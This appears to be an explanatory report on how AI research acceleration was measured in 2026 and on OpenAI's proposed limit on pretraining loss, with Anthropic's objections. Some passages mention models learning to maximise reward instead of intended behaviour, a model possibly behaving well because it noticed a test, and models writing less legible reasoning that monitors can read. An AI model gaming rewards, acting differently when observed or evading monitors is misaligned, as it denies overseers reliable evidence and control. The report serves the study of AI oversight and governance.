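As the tests of AI research saturated, Anthropic turned to evidence from its own operations, starting with its staff's opinions. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report, but its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model was automating a field persuaded it to agree.

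People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. Those tools are now old, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them. Timing people has also become harder because many developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, as METR noted in a February 2026 progress report.

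In August 2026, Anthropic published another risk report. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

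METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On the same day, 5 November, METR released a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main public measurement compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using an index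 that combines many benchmark scores.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |

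METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The conclusion also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public models, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of the unreleased models, which outsiders normally don't see, rule that out.

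AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's own conclusion was narrower because it covered abilities on well-specified tasks, the kind models do best on.

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra, who did not work on METR's study and had not seen the unredacted version, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

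The answer is less clear from the published numbers, because Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two and the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides. The threshold also requires that AI be the plausible cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, then 80 per cent of the increase is 0.72, and AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. This calculation is rough and depends heavily on METR's guess, and Anthropic's wording may not require it.

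A doubling is also a later warning than it sounds. Cotra works backwards from it in three steps:

1. Capabilities grow through both extra compute and better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. They would have to triple their rate if they had supplied half of the original growth, or increase it 2.5-fold if they had supplied two-thirds. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
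2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold gain in algorithms then needs four to nine times as much effective labour.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra's guess for the current figure is about ten times.

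Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but METR found self-assessments of this kind unreliable. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. If it is even roughly right, AI was doing much of the company's research by the time progress doubled.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had withheld from the public a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and to share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely. METR also listed important evidence it could not discuss.

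Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because publishing a better training method would help every rival move faster. But secrecy also protects the company's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. After IBM published its quantum circuits and results, independent groups could find the weak points within months, but only METR and Anthropic can examine the evidence in this case. Mowshowitz has suggested that Congress demand the full report.

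Even full publication might not settle whether the rate is above or below two, so a framework could specify in advance how to treat the uncertainty. IBM's sampling team reported the lower end of its fidelity range to avoid overstating the success it was claiming. For a danger threshold, the cautious choice would be the upper end. In METR's main estimate, the upper end is 2.8, which is above Anthropic's factor of two, and the lower end is 1.5, which is below it.

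## The proposed limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Loss is simpler to measure than a company's rate of progress, and developers already calculate it during training. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a level and not go past it until they had better ways to monitor AI. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to start the discussion. Twelve days later, Anthropic published its figures, along with reasons why a limit of this kind could stop the wrong models.

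### What loss measures

Pretraining loss measures only the result of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. It does not measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

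loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.9. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss is their average, 0.60. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

Researchers also call this number log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 1.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 1.8 equally likely tokens each time.

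A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, because predictable text takes less space to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from training such a compressor. On this view, falling loss is central to understanding how AI advances. Pachocki also notes that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its loss, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Developers can therefore use loss to track pretraining separately from improvements in reasoning.

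### OpenAI's figures and the first limit

The table gives some of OpenAI's values, as reported by overfeed.news and the Chinese news site 凤凰网, with the perplexity calculated from each.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
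| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them yet. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

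OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code for the test. Testers need material that the model has never seen, because a model that had memorised a text would predict it almost perfectly. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion with OpenAI staff, quotes them as calling their unpublished codebase the best such material they have. They joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). OpenAI has said little about the sample's size except that it is small.

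Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (full passage quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to work less well as loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested.

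Pachocki's limit would halt progress on one measure, pretraining loss, until safety research caught up, whereas the EU and American compute thresholds add duties but let training continue. He didn't propose a number for the first limit, and Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI quickly said that the company wasn't yet making a specific proposal.

### The same error, counted in different pieces

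Companies divide text into tokens differently, which affects the average error per token. Suppose two models each have a total error of 80 on the same text. One divides the text into 100 tokens and scores 80/100, or 0.8. The other divides it into 80 and scores 80/80, or 1.0. The first looks much better, although both predicted the text equally well.

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If both companies used the same limit without an adjustment, Anthropic's models would seem closer to it than they were. A simple correction is to measure loss per character. If the text in the example has 400 characters, both models have a loss of 0.2 per character. The OpenAI staff who responded also said that an adjustment wouldn't be hard, but the companies would still have to agree on it and on what text to use.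 A model trained mostly on code, for example, would have an advantage on OpenAI's sample.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, makes the same criticism about tokens and adds the more basic one that predicting text well is little evidence of what an AI agent will do with access to real systems. O'Shei would instead test behaviour in isolated environments. Those tests would measure the danger more directly, but developers can measure loss without first thinking of a particular danger.

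### Combining many benchmarks into one score

In Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, Jared Kaplan compared loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI created the index, building on Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a short guide to the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical technique for placing models and tests on the same scale. In its basic form, the formula is

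expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how quickly scores rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A model 10 points above that difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one 20 points above it should score 88 per cent. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results.

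The index doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI can also add harder benchmarks when older ones saturate, provided that some models have scores on both the old and the new ones. But the result depends on which benchmarks the index includes, and a point on its scale has no meaning outside the index.

Anthropic has its own version, usually called AECI. According to *Epoch AI*, a companion page to the guide, AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few results link the internal and public data, so AECI scores should not be compared directly with Epoch AI's published scores.

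### Equal loss, different ability

Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. 凤凰网 gives Pachocki's main reasons for also using it as a limit. Loss summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as a benchmark, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested. Developers can also measure it before the reinforcement learning stage, which carries risks of its own.

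Kaplan's first objection is that loss leaves out the large gains from reinforcement learning. These figures from both companies, reported by 凤凰网, show the problem:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

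OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses come from different texts, so they are comparable only within each company. A limit of 0.89 would have let OpenAI train o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 was more capable by 12 points.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much a limit on loss would slow progress. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, corrected for token size, then fitted a formula that predicts the model's ECI score from its loss and release date.

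At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of that improvement came from something other than lower loss. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doesn't consider that fatal to the proposal, since half speed might be an improvement or even the right amount of slowing. But companies that couldn't improve pretraining would probably put more money and staff into other ways of improving their models, and the estimate doesn't measure how fast they would progress then.

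### How a developer could look weaker

Kaplan's second objection is that a limit would give developers a reason to inflate their measured loss, which they could do with almost no downside. They could change how the learning rate falls towards the end of training, add a second training goal alongside text prediction, train the model in a way that doesn't produce ordinary next-token probabilities, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the final product after reinforcement learning.

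Developers could avoid the limit without deliberately cheating. Customers don't care about pretraining loss, so a company choosing between two equally good training methods could pick the one with the higher loss. Kaplan thinks a combined capability score is harder to manipulate. To lower it, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors would have a better chance of catching a lie.

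Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would assign zero probability to a token that appears in the text, but it could still be very capable.

Davidmanheim nevertheless considers loss harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives, except when a company deliberately sabotages its score on a particular text. This may be right when the alternative is a benchmark that a model can recognise and fail on purpose. An inspector with access to the training code could also look for the changes on Kaplan's list, though manipulation might be hard to tell from a legitimate research choice.

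### The risk of more reinforcement learning

The third objection is that the limit could make AI more dangerous. Kaplan expects that if companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would take smaller, cheaper base models and train them with more intensive reinforcement learning. They might also move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit wouldn't cover it.

Anthropic runs thousands of simulated environments in which models practise tasks for rewards. A mistake in an environment's reward system can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what people want, and such mistakes matter more as training becomes more intensive. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments.

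As evidence that stronger pretraining can help, Kaplan published results from automated alignment audits of four Claude models that had the same training after pretraining. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, and the scores fell with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He thinks better base models learn more general lessons from alignment training. But he calls the evidence preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at noticing that it might be in a test. It may have behaved well partly for that reason.

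OpenAI is mainly concerned that better pretraining makes models harder to monitor. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that AI monitors can improve along with the models they watch, and judges that limiting only pretraining would be the greater risk.

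Both companies describe real problems, and the four audit scores are too little evidence to settle which is worse. But the scores are a reason to consider how a limit would affect what companies do next, as well as which models it would stop.

### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track several other things alongside it:

- a combined measure of the finished model's abilities, such as the ECI;
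- tests of whether a model can escape monitoring;
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how much of that work still involves people.

He also wants companies to wait a number of days after they finish training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities, so that evaluators have time to test it first.

A combined index would have shown the difference between o3 and GPT-4.5, but only after both models were finished. Anthropic also has its own version of the type of measure it is proposing, and built it mostly from benchmarks that outsiders can't see. OpenAI is in a similar position with a loss measured on its own code.

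Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to limiting the abilities of trained models, whatever the measure. He argues that companies would keep discovering better methods while they waited, and might use them all at once when the limit ended or a rival stole them. He would prefer to cap the compute companies can use or, failing that, to require a delay before they use new models. Pachocki's milestone would also require strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which Stein-Perlman doubts anyone will have soon.

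### The sharp fall in 2026

In an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and a co-author examined 13 of OpenAI's models and fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's Swedish report on the analysis, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range for the acceleration as about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

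How soon a limit would take effect depends on how fast loss falls. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. Getting from there to 0.70 would take OpenAI about two and a half months at the newer rate, or about a year and a half at the older one.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI used so little held-out text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that. If the new method produces fewer tokens and there was no correction, GPT-4o's loss would look too high. That could make the first part of the curve look flatter than it was, but it wouldn't explain a sharp fall two years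 later.

Ord also pointed out that newer models train more heavily on code, which could make them better at predicting OpenAI's codebase without a matching gain elsewhere. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring, because losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated across the 19 open models, and using one type of text rather than another hardly changed the main estimate. But those models aren't OpenAI's, so the same might not hold for its curve.

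If the fall is real, it could have a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then caught up by fixing its problems and applying a backlog of improvements, with plenty of spare compute to use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks METR should have treated this catch-up as the default explanation.

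Anthropic's curve gives some support to that view. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. Progress sped up in 2026, but METR found the change smaller than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's unusually flat curve before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

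The ECI didn't rise faster when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. In a research note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. A model that got better at this could score higher on benchmarks even if its loss barely changed. METR warns that such notes get less review than its research reports and may not represent the organisation's view.

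Loss and the ECI had also diverged earlier, in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a speed-up around the time companies introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it allowed only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, finds that the rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat during its speed-up. A limit on loss would have registered the 2026 change but missed the 2024 one, while a limit on the ECI would have done the reverse.

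### Loss compared with compute

Despite its faults, loss has one clear advantage over training compute. It should reflect gains from more efficient pretraining, which total compute does not. According to thezvi, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considered loss much better than compute alone because efficiency gains account for so much of the acceleration in AI research.

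Kaplan agrees that compute reflects a model's abilities far less well than loss does, which fits his disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. Compute is still easier to plan around, because a company can only forecast loss before training a model. However, the company could check loss during pretraining and stop before reaching a limit.

Compute also has a common unit, the operation, which is roughly the same in any company's data centre, even if people disagree about which operations to count. A loss of 0.70 can't be compared across companies until everyone agrees on which text to use and how to divide it into tokens.

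### Who would measure and who could check

Each company currently measures its own models on its own material. OpenAI's codebase is useful as a test because it is secret, but the secrecy also stops outsiders from repeating the test. If OpenAI published the sample, other companies could check their models on it, but the text might then end up in training data and no longer be a fair test. An independent organisation could hold a secret text and test every company's base models on it. It would need access to the models' token probabilities, including those of unreleased models, and would have to replace the text from time to time.

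Access to unreleased models matters because Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their best models internal. Anthropic's November model scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Ifeng (凤凰网) reports that both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, outside staff who work at a company with access similar to its own employees'.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let evaluators from several organisations monitor its key metrics. It proposes three such metrics: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Evaluators could check reported losses too. But as METR found in its October assessment, evaluators can have good access and still be unable to publish most of their best evidence.

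The proposal is entirely voluntary, and no regulator would enforce the limit. By early December, the companies had not agreed on a text, a number for the first limit or a definition of the milestone that would let them go past it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the limit as a way to further the safety standards that companies had agreed to develop under the White House Accords. Anthropic has meanwhile taken a step that doesn't depend on measuring loss. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on securing its models' files.
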